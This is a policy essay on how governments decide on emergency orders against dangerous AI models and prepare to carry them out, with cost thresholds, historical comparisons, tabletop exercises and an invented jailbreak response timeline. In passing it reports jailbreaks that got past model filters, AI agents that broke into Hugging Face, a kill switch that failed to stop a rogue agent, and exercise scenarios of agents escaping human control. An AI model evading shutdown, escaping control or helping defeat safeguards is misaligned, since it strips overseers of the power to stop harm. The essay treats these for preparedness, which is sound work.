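An emergency order gives defenders a few months at most, and officials who take weeks to decide can use up much of that time. Waiting is sometimes right, because a test next week may answer a question that can't be answered today. But officials also wait for reasons unrelated to the evidence, such as fear of blame or reluctance to lose a useful tool. A small calculation shows how much those reasons can matter.

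### When an order is worth its cost

Suppose an official can restrict a model for a month. Let *p* be the probability that the model will otherwise contribute to a disaster, *L* the loss from that disaster (here a sum of money, not the lag between models), *e* the share of the loss that the order would avert, and *C* the cost of the order. The order is worthwhile if its expected benefit, *p* × *e* × *L*, exceeds *C*. The official should therefore act when

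*p* > *C* / (*e* × *L*)

In an example with invented numbers, an emergency order costs $2 billion and would avert 60% of a $100 billion disaster. The order is worth giving if the probability of disaster is above 2 / (0.6 × 100), or 3.3%. An official who fears blame for a false alarm, and so counts the order's cost at five times its real value, waits until the probability reaches 16.7%. (If the official inflates the cost only when the alarm turns out to be false, the figure is 14.7%.) Between 3.3% and 16.7%, this official will not give the order, even though the country would gain from it on average.

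Each cause of delay changes one of these quantities or the official's estimate of it. The table changes them one at a time, starting from 3.3%:

| Cause of delay | What changes | Invented example | New threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous tests | The estimate of *p* | Two equally good tests suggest 2% and 18%, and the official uses 2% instead of the 10% average | Still 3.3%, but the official does not act |
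| Visible costs, invisible benefits | The weight on *L* | The official counts only a quarter of the loss averted | 13.3% |
| Fear of losing to China | *C* rises and *e* falls | A smaller lead adds $2 billion, and foreign models cut *e* to 0.4 | 10% |
| Dependence on a few developers | *C* rises | Wider economic damage adds $3 billion | 8.3% |
| Divided agencies | *e* falls | Two months of argument cut *e* to 0.4 | 5% |
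| Too few technical staff | *e* falls | Testing takes an extra month and cuts *e* to 0.5 | 4% |
| Trust in voluntary promises | *e* seems lower | The official expects the company to prevent half of what the order would | 6.7% |
| The state's own use of the model | *C* rises | Lost military and intelligence work adds $5 billion | 11.7% |

These causes compound, so an official who weighs costs five times too heavily and also trusts the company to do half the work waits until the probability reaches 33%. Waiting can also raise the threshold for acting. If *e* falls by 0.1 each month as other developers catch up, the threshold rises from 3.3% to 5% after two months and 10% after four, so an official who has already waited needs stronger evidence than one who acts at once.

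### Unclear evidence and too few people to judge it

A test that finds a model safe is weaker evidence than one that finds it dangerous. The model may become more dangerous once somebody connects it to other software, as Nguyen notes in Ferren and Nguyen's *Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight*. Officials who wait for every test to agree may therefore wait indefinitely.

Officials also lack a standard for how much risk is acceptable. According to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), the first risk analyses for nuclear systems established limits that society accepted, but governments have not agreed on any for AI. Two officials who both put the probability of disaster at 5% can therefore disagree about whether to act, with no agreed limit to settle the question.

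Officials also do not know how far to trust warnings from developers. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, thinks many of these warnings are sincere. But in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, he points out that the American companies issuing them are vulnerable to cheaper competitors, many of them Chinese, which stricter rules might hold back. An official who discounts every warning will also discount the true ones. It is better for officials to reproduce the developer's test results than to guess at its motives, but that takes staff.

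The US government has few people who can do this. CAISI is so short of money that OpenAI, whose models it tests, has asked policymakers to increase the center's funding, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that in October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. That would put expertise closer to the president but leave fewer experienced people at the center. Ferren says the government has also cut its cybersecurity workforce substantially. He suspects that the Treasury got the job of coordinating software fixes because it is one of the few departments with capacity left.

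Even a well-staffed agency would struggle to estimate the probability of a disaster by itself. Hersman and Nelson note that governments lack the companies' data on suspicious users and their knowledge of the models, while companies lack the classified intelligence on who is trying to build weapons.

Responsibility is also split among agencies within the government. deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues warn in *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* that the June order's classified cyber tests run parallel to CAISI's and may leave companies unsure which agency to deal with. S&P Global reported that when a House committee asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, whether his staff had analysed Fable 5 themselves, he said that assessment was the job of another part of the Commerce Department. Dividing the work this way is reasonable if the testers'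 findings quickly reach the office that can issue an order, but otherwise that office is left waiting to learn how dangerous a model is.

Disputes over jurisdiction may also slow Congress. In November, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special House panel on AI to protect their committees' jurisdictions, according to Lau and colleagues. A new House caucus plans to assess AI incidents quickly and advise Congress, but it has no authority to order a response.

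### Costs that everyone can see

When the government restricted Fable 5, customers lost a service and Anthropic lost sales. Critics argued that the shutdown gave Chinese developers time to catch up, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Nobody could identify anyone the order had saved. Transformer's opinion piece *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* asked what the order had achieved. The question is fair, but even if the order had prevented an attack, officials could not fully answer it, because the attack would not have happened.

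Specialists sometimes try to make the danger as visible as the costs. In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector, carried a dozen test tubes into a White House office building. According to Hersman and Nelson, he told officials that the tubes held the ingredients of a pandemic and that a chatbot had given him the recipe. Such a demonstration can correct an official who underweights *L*, but it proves little about *p*, because a trained scientist can do more with a recipe than most people can.

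If officials issued an order against one model, its customers and investors would complain the same day. Public opinion is not an obvious obstacle to acting, since 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast in a September poll reported in Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). But most of those people would not notice the order.

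Investors have a strong influence because so much of the economy depends on a few companies. President Trump sees AI as an engine of the stock market, the Associated Press reports. Nvidia, which makes the chips that most developers use, lost about $1 trillion in market value in the days after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a scandal in November. Trump then pressed the company's directors to reinstate him, according to Lau and colleagues. A president who intervenes over one executive may also hesitate to let an agency switch off a leading product, although the Nvidia case did not involve a dangerous model. A fall in a developer's share price also exaggerates the economic harm of restricting its model, because if customers switch to a rival's model, the rival gains much of what the developer loses.

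Leading companies can also lobby officials before a decision. Trump was due to sign the executive order on AI testing on 21 May but withdrew it at the last minute, partly because technology executives objected, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. The government also feared that a long review would weaken American companies against Chinese ones, and it shortened the review before Trump signed the order.

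Fear of China can also be a reason to restrict a model, since a foreign intelligence service may be the user officials most want to stop. Rivalry with China therefore does not always delay an order, but officials who already want to wait can cite it as a national security reason for doing so.

### Relying on promises

Officials who trust a company to fix a problem see less reason to compel it. When Trump signed the executive order on 2 June, the White House said it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models", because that would chill free speech and innovation, according to Fortune. In September it reached a voluntary accord with six companies. After a meeting on 3 December, it announced that the companies would publish a timetable by the end of the month for technical controls on matters including cybersecurity and biosecurity, and would adopt minimum standards for their internal controls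 by 31 January 2027, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report on the White House statement by the Russian state agency Sputnik.

These promises could reduce the danger, but a timetable does not stop an attack that comes before the promised measures are in place. Officials should lower their estimate of the danger only for measures a company has already taken, such as a filter that government testers have tried to break.

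Relying on cooperation can also make officials reluctant to offend the companies. In October the president's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned developers that they could face consequences if they did not report and deal with security incidents. In November it advised agencies to limit companies' liability for such incidents for 12 months to encourage reporting, according to Bloomberg, as relayed by the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk. Leniency may well produce more reports. But if the officials who rely on those reports also decide whether to restrict a model, they may worry that companies will stop sharing information after a tough order.

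Industry opposition does not fully explain the lack of binding rules, because some companies asked for them. In September, OpenAI called on Congress to require incident reports, independent assessments and tests that a model must pass before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that such appeals met resistance from Trump and Congress. However, a company that wants general rules can still fight an order against its own model.

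### When the government wants the capability for itself

A model that can break into foreign networks is useful to the agencies that conduct such operations. Ferren writes that the Pentagon is seeking nearly $30 billion for AI infrastructure and pursuing offensive cyber operations that use AI. Officials say a targeting system that includes Claude cut the time needed to select targets in Iran from days to minutes. The Pentagon kept using Claude after declaring Anthropic a supply chain risk, because it struggled to find a replacement.

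This dependence makes it more harmful to order a model switched off for everyone. On 5 June Trump signed a memorandum that directs national security agencies to make sure no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* observes that, a week later, the government made Anthropic cut allied governments off from AI they depended on, which the memorandum forbids companies to do to the United States.

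The military has little reason to delay an order that exempts the government, because the armed forces would lose nothing and might gain from fewer rivals being able to use the model. It has more reason to delay a public warning, which would help everyone close the security holes that an intelligence agency wants to use. Jen Roberts, one of deBlanc-Knowles's colleagues, expects classified tests of new models to give the United States an intelligence advantage by showing how well each can attack.

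Governments have kept such secrets before. The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Windows for more than five years. It told Microsoft only in early 2017, after someone stole its tool for exploiting the flaw. Microsoft published a patch in March, but many organisations had not installed it by 12 May, when the WannaCry attack used the stolen tool. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted about a third of England's NHS trusts, which run its hospitals. The hospitals share the blame because they had two months to install the patch, but an earlier warning would have given them years.

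Two people who coordinate American policy on AI dangers work for institutions with this conflict of interest. Jay Clayton, who heads the Super Intelligence Force, is also director of national intelligence, and his deputy on the force, Emil Michael, is a senior Defense Department official. Their experience is valuable, but a civilian official responsible for network defence should be able to demand a decision from them.

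### The Boeing 737 MAX and Ebola

Other regulators have waited too long even when they had clear powers. On 29 October 2018 a new Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people, after a faulty sensor reading led flight-control software to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. Nine days later the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to add emergency instructions to the flight manual. In December it estimated that the fault, if uncorrected, could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the planes fly while Boeing worked on the software.

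A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019 and killed 157 people. China grounded the model the next day, and Britain and the European Union followed on 12 March. That evening the FAA said it had found no basis for a grounding. It grounded the model on 13 March, after satellite data and wreckage pointed to similarities between the two crashes.

In 2023 the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that some FAA engineers had recommended an earlier grounding. One engineer's preliminary estimate implied about a 25% chance of another crash within 60 days. If a crash kills 150 people, that is an expected loss of about 38 lives. The engineer lacked detailed flight data and never finished the estimate, and managers did not review it. They preferred to wait for firmer evidence, which is often good engineering practice but can be a poor rule in an emergency.

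A House committee investigated why officials had trusted the plane. Its September 2020 report blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness, and the FAA's "grossly insufficient oversight". Boeing was under pressure to compete with Airbus, some Boeing employees did certification work on the FAA's behalf, and FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own experts at the company's request. The FAA had several of the problems that cause delay in AI policy, even though it has far more staff, data and legal power than CAISI.

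The World Health Organization (WHO) was even slower to respond to Ebola in West Africa. It announced the outbreak in Guinea on 23 March 2014 but did not declare an international emergency until 8 August, 138 days later, when more than 900 people had died. The epidemic eventually killed over 11,000. In July 2015, an independent panel found "significant and unjustifiable delays" in the declaration. Journalists obtained internal emails showing that officials had feared angering the affected countries and damaging their economies. That fear had some basis, since nearly a quarter of WHO's member states later imposed travel bans or other measures that WHO had not recommended.

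Earlier criticism for acting too fast may have made WHO more cautious. In April 2009, it declared an emergency within days of learning about a new strain of swine flu. The pandemic proved milder than officials had feared, and a committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly accused WHO of exaggerating the threat. Officials who remember such criticism have a reason to worry more about raising another false alarm.

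The comparisons have limits. The FAA knew how many 737 MAX aircraft were flying and how often they had crashed, so its engineers could estimate a crash rate. Nobody has a comparable record of attempts to build a pandemic virus with AI. Grounding a plane also ends the danger from its fault, whereas attackers who lose access to one AI model can switch to another. This makes early action more valuable for AI but each order less effective.

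Aviation regulators had two crashes to learn from, but the first engineered pandemic could be so large a disaster that officials could not justify waiting for a second. An AI official must therefore act on the kind of test results that FAA managers considered too preliminary.

### Delay and haste in 2026

The administration's resistance to binding rules fits this account. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Trump signed an order with voluntary measures 56 days later. In between, his economic adviser Kevin Hassett compared a possible process for AI models to drug approval. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, walked this back the same evening, according to the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. In September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Trump still wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Gold, 2026, *White House is isolated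 in brushing off AI safety*).

The order of 12 June does not fit the view that officials act too late because they overweight the cost of acting. They restricted Fable 5 three days after its release, on disputed evidence, so they can't have given the order's cost five times its real weight. They may have given it too little weight because of the administration's quarrel with Anthropic, since officials worry less about harming a company they dislike. In the invented example, an official who gives the cost only a fifth of its real weight acts at a probability of 0.7%. Alternatively, Amazon's demonstration may have persuaded officials that the danger was far more likely than Anthropic believed.

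A lack of preparation can explain both delay and haste. Just Security argues that Washington had no playbook and had discarded tools that might have supplied one, including a Biden-era system for collecting companies' safety test results. Without an agreed threshold or a set of mild measures, officials can fail to act on a danger for weeks and then issue the bluntest order available. Lawfare warns that improvised responses risk both overreaction and delay, and cites Hassett's idea as an example.

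Officials were partly prepared in June. Anthropic says that the US government, UK AISI and others had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its release. But officials had no rule for deciding what to do about such results. If they had agreed beforehand to act on a jailbreak only when it gave help that other available models could not, they would have known what to check when Amazon's report arrived.

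The administration left this gap partly by choice. Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", according to S&P Global. But Just Security notes that unless the government accepts broader safety rules, Commerce may have no option except private orders to single companies. The administration refused to write rules in advance but still intervened, privately and case by case. Four weeks after the White House denied overseeing all new models, Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, CNA reported.

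However, a lack of preparation explains the haste better than the delay. The FAA had risk guidelines, experts and undisputed authority, and WHO had a written procedure with an expert committee, yet both waited. A prepared government is less likely to order the wrong thing, but it also needs something that makes an unwilling official decide.

### Ways to make officials decide

One remedy is a law that imposes restrictions automatically when set conditions are met, so that no official has to risk a career by deciding to impose them. For example, if two independent teams confirm that a model gives novices dangerous help with a pathogen, the law could bar the developer from publishing the model's weights for 14 days.

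The objection to automatic rules is that they can't allow for exceptions. Anthropic argues that if any narrow jailbreak triggered a recall, the government would halt essentially all new releases by leading developers. A trigger also works only if someone finishes the test. The FAA engineer estimated a risk 13 times what the agency's guidelines allowed, but an automatic rule would have had no effect until the estimate was finished. An official who wants to avoid a trigger can withhold data or money from the testers. Automatic measures should therefore be short, apply mainly to irreversible steps, and rely on tests that more than one body may run.

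A deadline for a written decision would leave officials in charge while making them accountable for inaction. Within 48 hours of a credible report, the secretary would have to issue an order or sign an explanation of why none is needed. If a disaster followed, investigators could read the explanation, so the secretary would have a reason to take that risk as seriously as the certain drawbacks of acting.

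Existing proposals mostly set deadlines for passing on information. According to Rep. Lieu's office, Rep. Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department, and give the department 48 hours to tell Congress about the most serious of these. A member of Congress who receives such a notice can ask questions but cannot make the commerce secretary answer within days.

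Critics can reply that a deadline leads to hasty decisions, since an official short of time may choose a shutdown because it is safer for his career. He may also sign a boilerplate response or miss the deadline, as the White House did when it missed the one for its testing framework by two days. The law could reduce the risk of a hasty shutdown by allowing a third answer, a short extension with a named test and a date for its result. If the secretary gave no answer, the evidence should go automatically to the responsible committees in Congress and to independent advisers.

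Such advisers could also be given the power to force a review, which the FAA engineers who favoured grounding lacked. In the EU, the scientific panel can already alert the AI Office about a model, though the law does not require the office to act. An American panel could, for example, have seven members with security clearances, any four of whom could require the secretary to reconsider and reply within two days.

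Advisers may err in the other direction, because they do not bear the consequences of a false alarm. Many of the best candidates for the role have also worked for a developer or hope to. A public record of advisers' past warnings would discourage careless ones, but it could also make good advisers look alarmist, because when a warning prevents a disaster, there is no disaster to show that the warning was right. It would be fairer to judge advisers by whether other testers could reproduce the results they relied on.

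Mild first steps cost less, so it is easier to take them on weak evidence. Suppose a three-day hold on publishing a model's weights costs $100 million and averts a tenth of the $100 billion loss. The hold is worthwhile if the probability of that loss is above 1%, which is less than a third of the threshold for the month-long order. The panel that reviewed WHO's response to Ebola wanted a similar first step, an intermediate alert that officials could issue before they were ready to declare a full emergency.

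Officials may treat a mild step as a substitute for a stronger one. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA issued new instructions to pilots and felt that this had dealt with the problem, and the planes kept flying for four months. A mild measure should therefore expire on a fixed date. Before that date, the official should have to publish any new test results and either order something stronger or explain why the danger has passed.

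## Rehearsing the response and judging whether a government is ready

A signed order has no practical effect until someone carries it out. The June 2026 order reached Anthropic at 2:21 p.m. San Francisco time on a weekday, and the company chose to obey it immediately. Much more will depend on preparation if officials send the next order at 3 a.m. to a company that rejects their evidence.

### People, contacts and draft orders

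Each government needs a list of people who may sign an order. The list should include the responsible secretary and at least two deputies. Each of them should have written authority, because a company could ask a court to cancel an order signed by a deputy who had no authority. The list should also specify how long staff should try one person before calling the next, perhaps 30 minutes.

Warnings also have to reach these people quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes CRITIC, a system the United States set up in 1959 for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery time to the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. By 1979, any official could write a warning, but only the NSA could send it on, and these warnings took priority over other messages. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a similar system for a government-run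 AI project. Such a system would work equally well for reports about private companies' models, provided that a duty officer screens them.

Technical staff need security clearances before an emergency, because background checks can take months. Keeping one desk staffed day and night takes about five people, since a week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them. Staffing separate desks for biology, AI engineering and cybersecurity would take about 15 people, which is a lot for an agency as small as CAISI. Staffing one desk and keeping the specialists on call would be cheaper.

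The duty officer needs at least two contacts at each developer who can have a model switched off. The officer also needs contacts at cloud companies, because several of them sell access to the leading models. The Strategist, a website of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes a related gap in Australia, where officials can quickly convene operators of critical infrastructure, but the infrastructure law does not treat frontier AI computing as a distinct source of risk. Contacts change jobs, so the duty officer should call them every month. Recording emergency calls would prevent disputes like the one over whether the White House had asked for Anthropic's help before it sent the letter.

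Lawyers should draft an order for each likely measure, leaving blanks for the model, the evidence and the conditions for lifting the order. They can settle the usual exemptions in advance, such as one for a developer's foreign engineers, which the June order lacked.

### Testing a shutdown

To shut down an online model, the provider has to refuse new requests, stop agents that are already working, make sure the cloud companies do the same, and check from outside that no copy still responds. Agents are the hardest part, because they may have started programs on other people's computers that keep running after the model stops. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* mentions, without details, a startup that paused testing after a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. This one report doesn't show how often kill switches fail, but it is a good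 reason to test them.

A developer can first test its shutdown switch on a copy of the model that no customer uses, then switch off a small share of the live service for ten minutes at a quiet hour. Netflix has long shut down its own servers at random to check that its service survives. The developer should run later tests without warning the engineers on duty. An independent observer, such as the testers California has proposed, should time each step and count the copies that still respond. The switch should not depend on any software that the model can edit.

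### Hospitals, utilities and agencies that depend on the model

Officials need to know who would be harmed by a shutdown and how soon. A hospital that uses a model to write up notes can go back to typing them for several days, but a water company that lets an agent adjust its pumps may have only minutes before the shutdown causes harm. Many organisations won't know which model they depend on because it is part of software they bought, so officials should also ask the suppliers.

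In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and hospitals that relied on them postponed operations. Officials who order an AI model shut down can at least warn hospitals first.

When a model becomes unavailable, the usual plan is to switch to another, but other providers may not have enough spare capacity. If a model with 40% of the market were lost, its rivals would have to handle two-thirds more work. Providers should therefore agree in advance to serve hospitals and utilities first. Essential services also need a way to work without any model, and should practise doing so for a day.

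These plans make an order easier to justify as well as easier to survive. If they halved the cost of the order in the earlier invented example, the minimum probability of disaster needed to justify it would fall from 3.3% to 1.7%.

### The 2024 study of American preparedness

Wasil and colleagues looked for gaps in the US government's preparations by imagining emergencies. For each threat, they wrote a plausible scenario and asked how the government could detect the danger, how it could respond, and what preparations were missing. They did not estimate how likely the scenarios were, arguing that a plausible threat is worth preparing for.

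In the story about loss of control, a company uses its new model to automate AI research, and the research speeds up roughly tenfold. The safety team asks for a pause, but the company's leaders refuse because they fear their competitors. Some employees are worried but do not know whom in government to tell.

In the theft scenario, a more cautious company wants to pause for a few months to build better safeguards. Before it does, a foreign state steals the model's weights, probably with an insider's help, and uses the model to build stronger models.

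In the biological scenario, a company finds dangerous capabilities in its model, adds safeguards and publishes the weights over the objections of some of its scientists. Within months, someone finds a cheap way around the safeguards. The government can do little by then, so the study focuses mostly on prevention, both for this case and for theft.

The study groups the gaps under detection, escalation and response. A developer that noticed a dangerous capability outside a formal safety test did not have to report it. A junior official who heard about it might not know whom to tell, and a senior official might not understand why it mattered. Even if the warning got through, there were few plans for acting on it.

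These conclusions come from reasoning about stories rather than testing any agency, so they show where a response could fail but not how often it would. Later events, including OpenAI's late discovery of its agents' attack on Hugging Face and the improvised order against Fable 5, support some of them.

The study made ten recommendations. On the public record, the United States has not fully carried out any of them, though secret plans may exist:

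| Recommendation | Position in December 2026 | Filled? |
|---|---|---|
| Regular government interviews with developers' employees | No known programme | No |
| A hotline staffed by AI security experts | Voluntary federal guidance tells developers to contact CAISI and the NSA; California has its own reporting office | Partly |
| Government auditors inside companies | Six companies promised to hire private auditors, with no known duty to warn the government | Partly |
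| An AI emergency office | The Super Intelligence Force deals with incidents but has no known emergency plan | Partly |
| More expertise and awareness of threats | Senior officials now follow frontier models closely, but CAISI is small and keeps losing leaders | Partly |
| Written plans and triggers | A secret cyber threshold exists, but no known plan says what to do when a dangerous model passes it | Partly |
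| Regular drills | CISA has run exercises, but no regular programme is known | Partly |
| Protection of weights | California makes large developers publish how they protect unreleased weights; no federal law sets a standard | Partly |
| Clear division of work among agencies | The roles of the NSA, CAISI and others still overlap | No |
| International coordination | The United States and China agreed on an incident channel, but neither has said it is working | Partly |

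One gap has grown because President Trump revoked President Biden's reporting rules for developers, and state laws have replaced only part of them. The study had treated those rules as a useful first step.

### What the exercises found

The federal government held its first AI incident exercise with companies in June 2024. HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* reports that more than 50 experts spent four hours on an imagined cybersecurity incident involving an AI system. Officials from Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia and other companies took part, and the exercise helped CISA and the companies learn whom to call, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise* explains that a later exercise tested a draft playbook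 for sharing information. CISA published the playbook in January 2025. It helps with sharing warnings about attacks but doesn't cover how to restrict a model.

Think tanks have since rehearsed harder decisions. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on an exercise that RAND, an American research organisation, ran four times from spring 2025. In each run, 11 to 14 people acted as the president's senior security advisers. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former officials and the rest were analysts. The participants first had to respond to a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, without knowing who was responsible. A week later in the scenario, they learned that AI agents had escaped human control and were spreading worldwide.

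Participants could not settle on a response before they knew who had attacked. If China had done it, they wanted to prepare for conflict, but if a rogue AI had done it, they needed China's help. Some measures made sense either way, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. But participants did not know which systems the government could shut down or which infrastructure to disconnect first, and they had no response plan. In one run, they realised that the AI might have compromised the telephone and internet networks they needed to coordinate.

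The organisers withheld the attacker's identity, so the exercise was almost certain to show that identity matters. The confusion about shutdowns is more informative because experienced officials encountered it without prompting.

RAND has also run a biological exercise ten times, with 119 participants. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, and several states and groups race to obtain similar weapons. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report that a central question was whether to restrict AI models or target the people who might misuse them. Participants gave the highest priority to better detection of outbreaks. This would save lives after a release, but it would not show officials that a model has started giving dangerous help.

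An earlier biological exercise, at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, had the same limitation. Its 14 participants included former officials, scientists and two people from a DNA supplier, but nobody from a leading developer of general-purpose models. The scenario began with 54,712 people already infected and ended with more than 60 million deaths (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025, *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*). In it, extremists had posed as a biotechnology startup and used specialised biological design tools. Participants discussed how to prevent the next such attack and concluded that existing security arrangements could not deal with it. An order against a chatbot would have done little here, because the attackers used other tools and had already released the virus.

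Other exercises revealed coordination problems. RAND ran seven games between June 2025 and April 2026 in which China exploited Americans' anger about AI and then attacked AI infrastructure. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* found that state and local officials might have to respond first, without clear communication with federal agencies. At an April 2025 simulation in Washington, participants played government agencies and foreign powers facing a possible loss of control at an AI company. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025).

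Governments outside the United States have started practising too. In spring 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, helped the Canadian think tank CIGI run a full-day exercise. CIGI's preliminary report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, urges governments to start planning for the most difficult cases immediately. AI companies also rehearse in private. Tom's Hardware, citing Axios, reports that their planning includes how to educate Congress after a major incident, though it would be better to do this beforehand.

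As far as the published results show, nobody in these exercises had to serve an order on a company, switch off a running model or move a hospital to its fallback. A tabletop discussion can reveal that a plan is missing, but not whether an existing plan works. The next exercise should involve the real duty desk and deputies, and use a test copy of a real model.

### An invented case, hour by hour

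Suppose Congress has given the commerce secretary a power like the one in the sample clauses above, with a 48-hour deadline for a written decision and a seven-day limit on the order unless a judge extends it.

On Friday 5 March 2027, an independent laboratory reports a jailbreak of a model that millions of people use online. In its trial, 14 of 40 untrained volunteers using the jailbroken model completed the hardest steps of a harmless task that resembles making a dangerous virus, compared with 5 of 40 using the internet alone. The model appears to multiply the chance of success by 2.8, but with so few people the 95% interval runs from about 1.1 to 7. There is roughly a three in four chance that the model at least doubles the chance of success.

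The developer replies that it can block the jailbreak, that the real virus would be harder to make, and that other models help just as much. Officials can check whether the jailbreak is blocked in hours and compare other models in about a day. Checking whether the real virus is harder to make would take months of laboratory work, so for now they must rely on a virologist's opinion.

| Time | What happens | Who acts | Where it could stall |
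|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 4 pm (hour 0) | The laboratory calls CAISI's duty desk and sends its prompts and data securely | Laboratory, duty officer | Nobody answers until Monday, or the laboratory fears a lawsuit for jailbreaking the model |
| 5 pm (hour 1) | The duty officer alerts the secretary's office and asks the developer to keep its logs and secure the weights | Duty officer, developer | The only contact is a press officer |
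| 6 pm to midnight (hours 2–8) | Two testers separately reproduce the jailbreak, and a virologist judges the answers dangerous | CAISI | CAISI has no access to the model without safeguards, or no cleared virologist |
| Saturday 1 am (hour 9) | The developer disputes the report but blocks the reported prompts; testers get through with new wording by 4 am | Developer, CAISI | Officials accept the first fix without retesting it |
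| 6 am (hour 14) | The secretary signs a limited order | Secretary or named deputy | Nobody can reach a signatory, or lawyers start from a blank page |
| 10 am (hour 18) | Testers find that one cloud company's copy lacks the new filter; the company suspends it, and two hospital groups switch to their fallback | CAISI, cloud company, hospitals | Nobody has a list of copies, or the fallback fails |
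| 4 pm (hour 24) | UK AISI confirms the jailbreak, and CAISI finds that no rival model helps as much | UK AISI, CAISI | Secrecy rules prevent CAISI from sharing the prompts with London |
| Sunday 4 pm (hour 48) | The secretary decides in writing to keep, tighten, narrow or lift the order | Secretary | The secretary signs a standard text without reading the new results |

The first order makes the developer block virology help for everyone except laboratories it has already vetted. It also forbids publishing the weights or deleting the logs. The rest of the service stays on, because the danger is confined to one subject that a broad filter can cover. If testers still got past the filter on Sunday, the secretary would suspend the service for everyone except approved users. If a rival model had proved equally helpful, officials would need to restrict that one too, or rely more on screening DNA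 orders.

Investigators may object to cutting off suspicious users, since losing access could warn those users that they are being watched. The FBI and CAISI should settle this in advance. A sensible rule would let investigators watch an account for a few hours if the provider can stop dangerous answers from reaching it.

The developer's objections should not delay its own reports. Ortega (2025), in *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats*, suggests that developers explain in writing, before releasing a model, why it does not threaten national security. They would then have 24 hours to report any discovery that weakens a claim in that document. Here the developer would have to report the jailbreak even while denying that the model was dangerous.

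The secretary must tell Congress about the order by Tuesday. The order lapses at 6 am on Saturday 13 March unless a judge extends it, so both sides go to court on Thursday. The judge finds the evidence credible and extends the order, which can last until 5 April. On 22 March the developer finishes a better filter. Two teams spend two days trying to defeat it with prompts the company has never seen. They fail, and the secretary lifts the order on 24 March. She would have had to lift it sooner if the trial had proved faulty.

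A fixed end date is easier to agree on before anyone has used the power. The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* notes that Pennsylvania's voters set a 21-day limit on emergency declarations, which the legislature can extend, only after the state had used its powers in the COVID-19 pandemic. The paper also argues that a laboratory's warning should not be enough without independent scrutiny, so CAISI repeats the test here before the secretary signs.

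An unprepared government could take far longer. If nobody read the report until 9 am on Monday, that would add 65 hours. If CAISI then needed two days to negotiate access and lawyers needed another day to write the order, the secretary would sign it late Thursday night, 151 hours after the call instead of 14.

### Questions for judging readiness

Records of what people have done are better evidence than plans or organisation charts. An inspector could ask for the following:

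- **Who can sign an order at three in the morning?** Written authority for each deputy, and the time it took to reach one in the last unannounced call.
- **Can government testers check a reported jailbreak within a day?** Timed results from past reports, including false ones that the testers correctly rejected.
- **Can they get the model without its safeguards on the same day?** A signed agreement with each developer, and the date when testers last used it.
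- **How long does it take to stop every copy?** An independent observer's record of a shutdown test that covered cloud companies and running agents.
- **Can essential services manage without the model?** A list of those that depend on it, and results from a day when they worked without it.
- **Would the order survive in court?** The result of a mock hearing in which an experienced lawyer argued for the developer.
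- **Does everyone know what would end the order?** Draft orders that state the conditions for lifting them, and a test that could show whether the developer has met them.
- **Did the last exercise lead to repairs?** A list of the faults it found, the date when somebody fixed each one, and the result of a second test.
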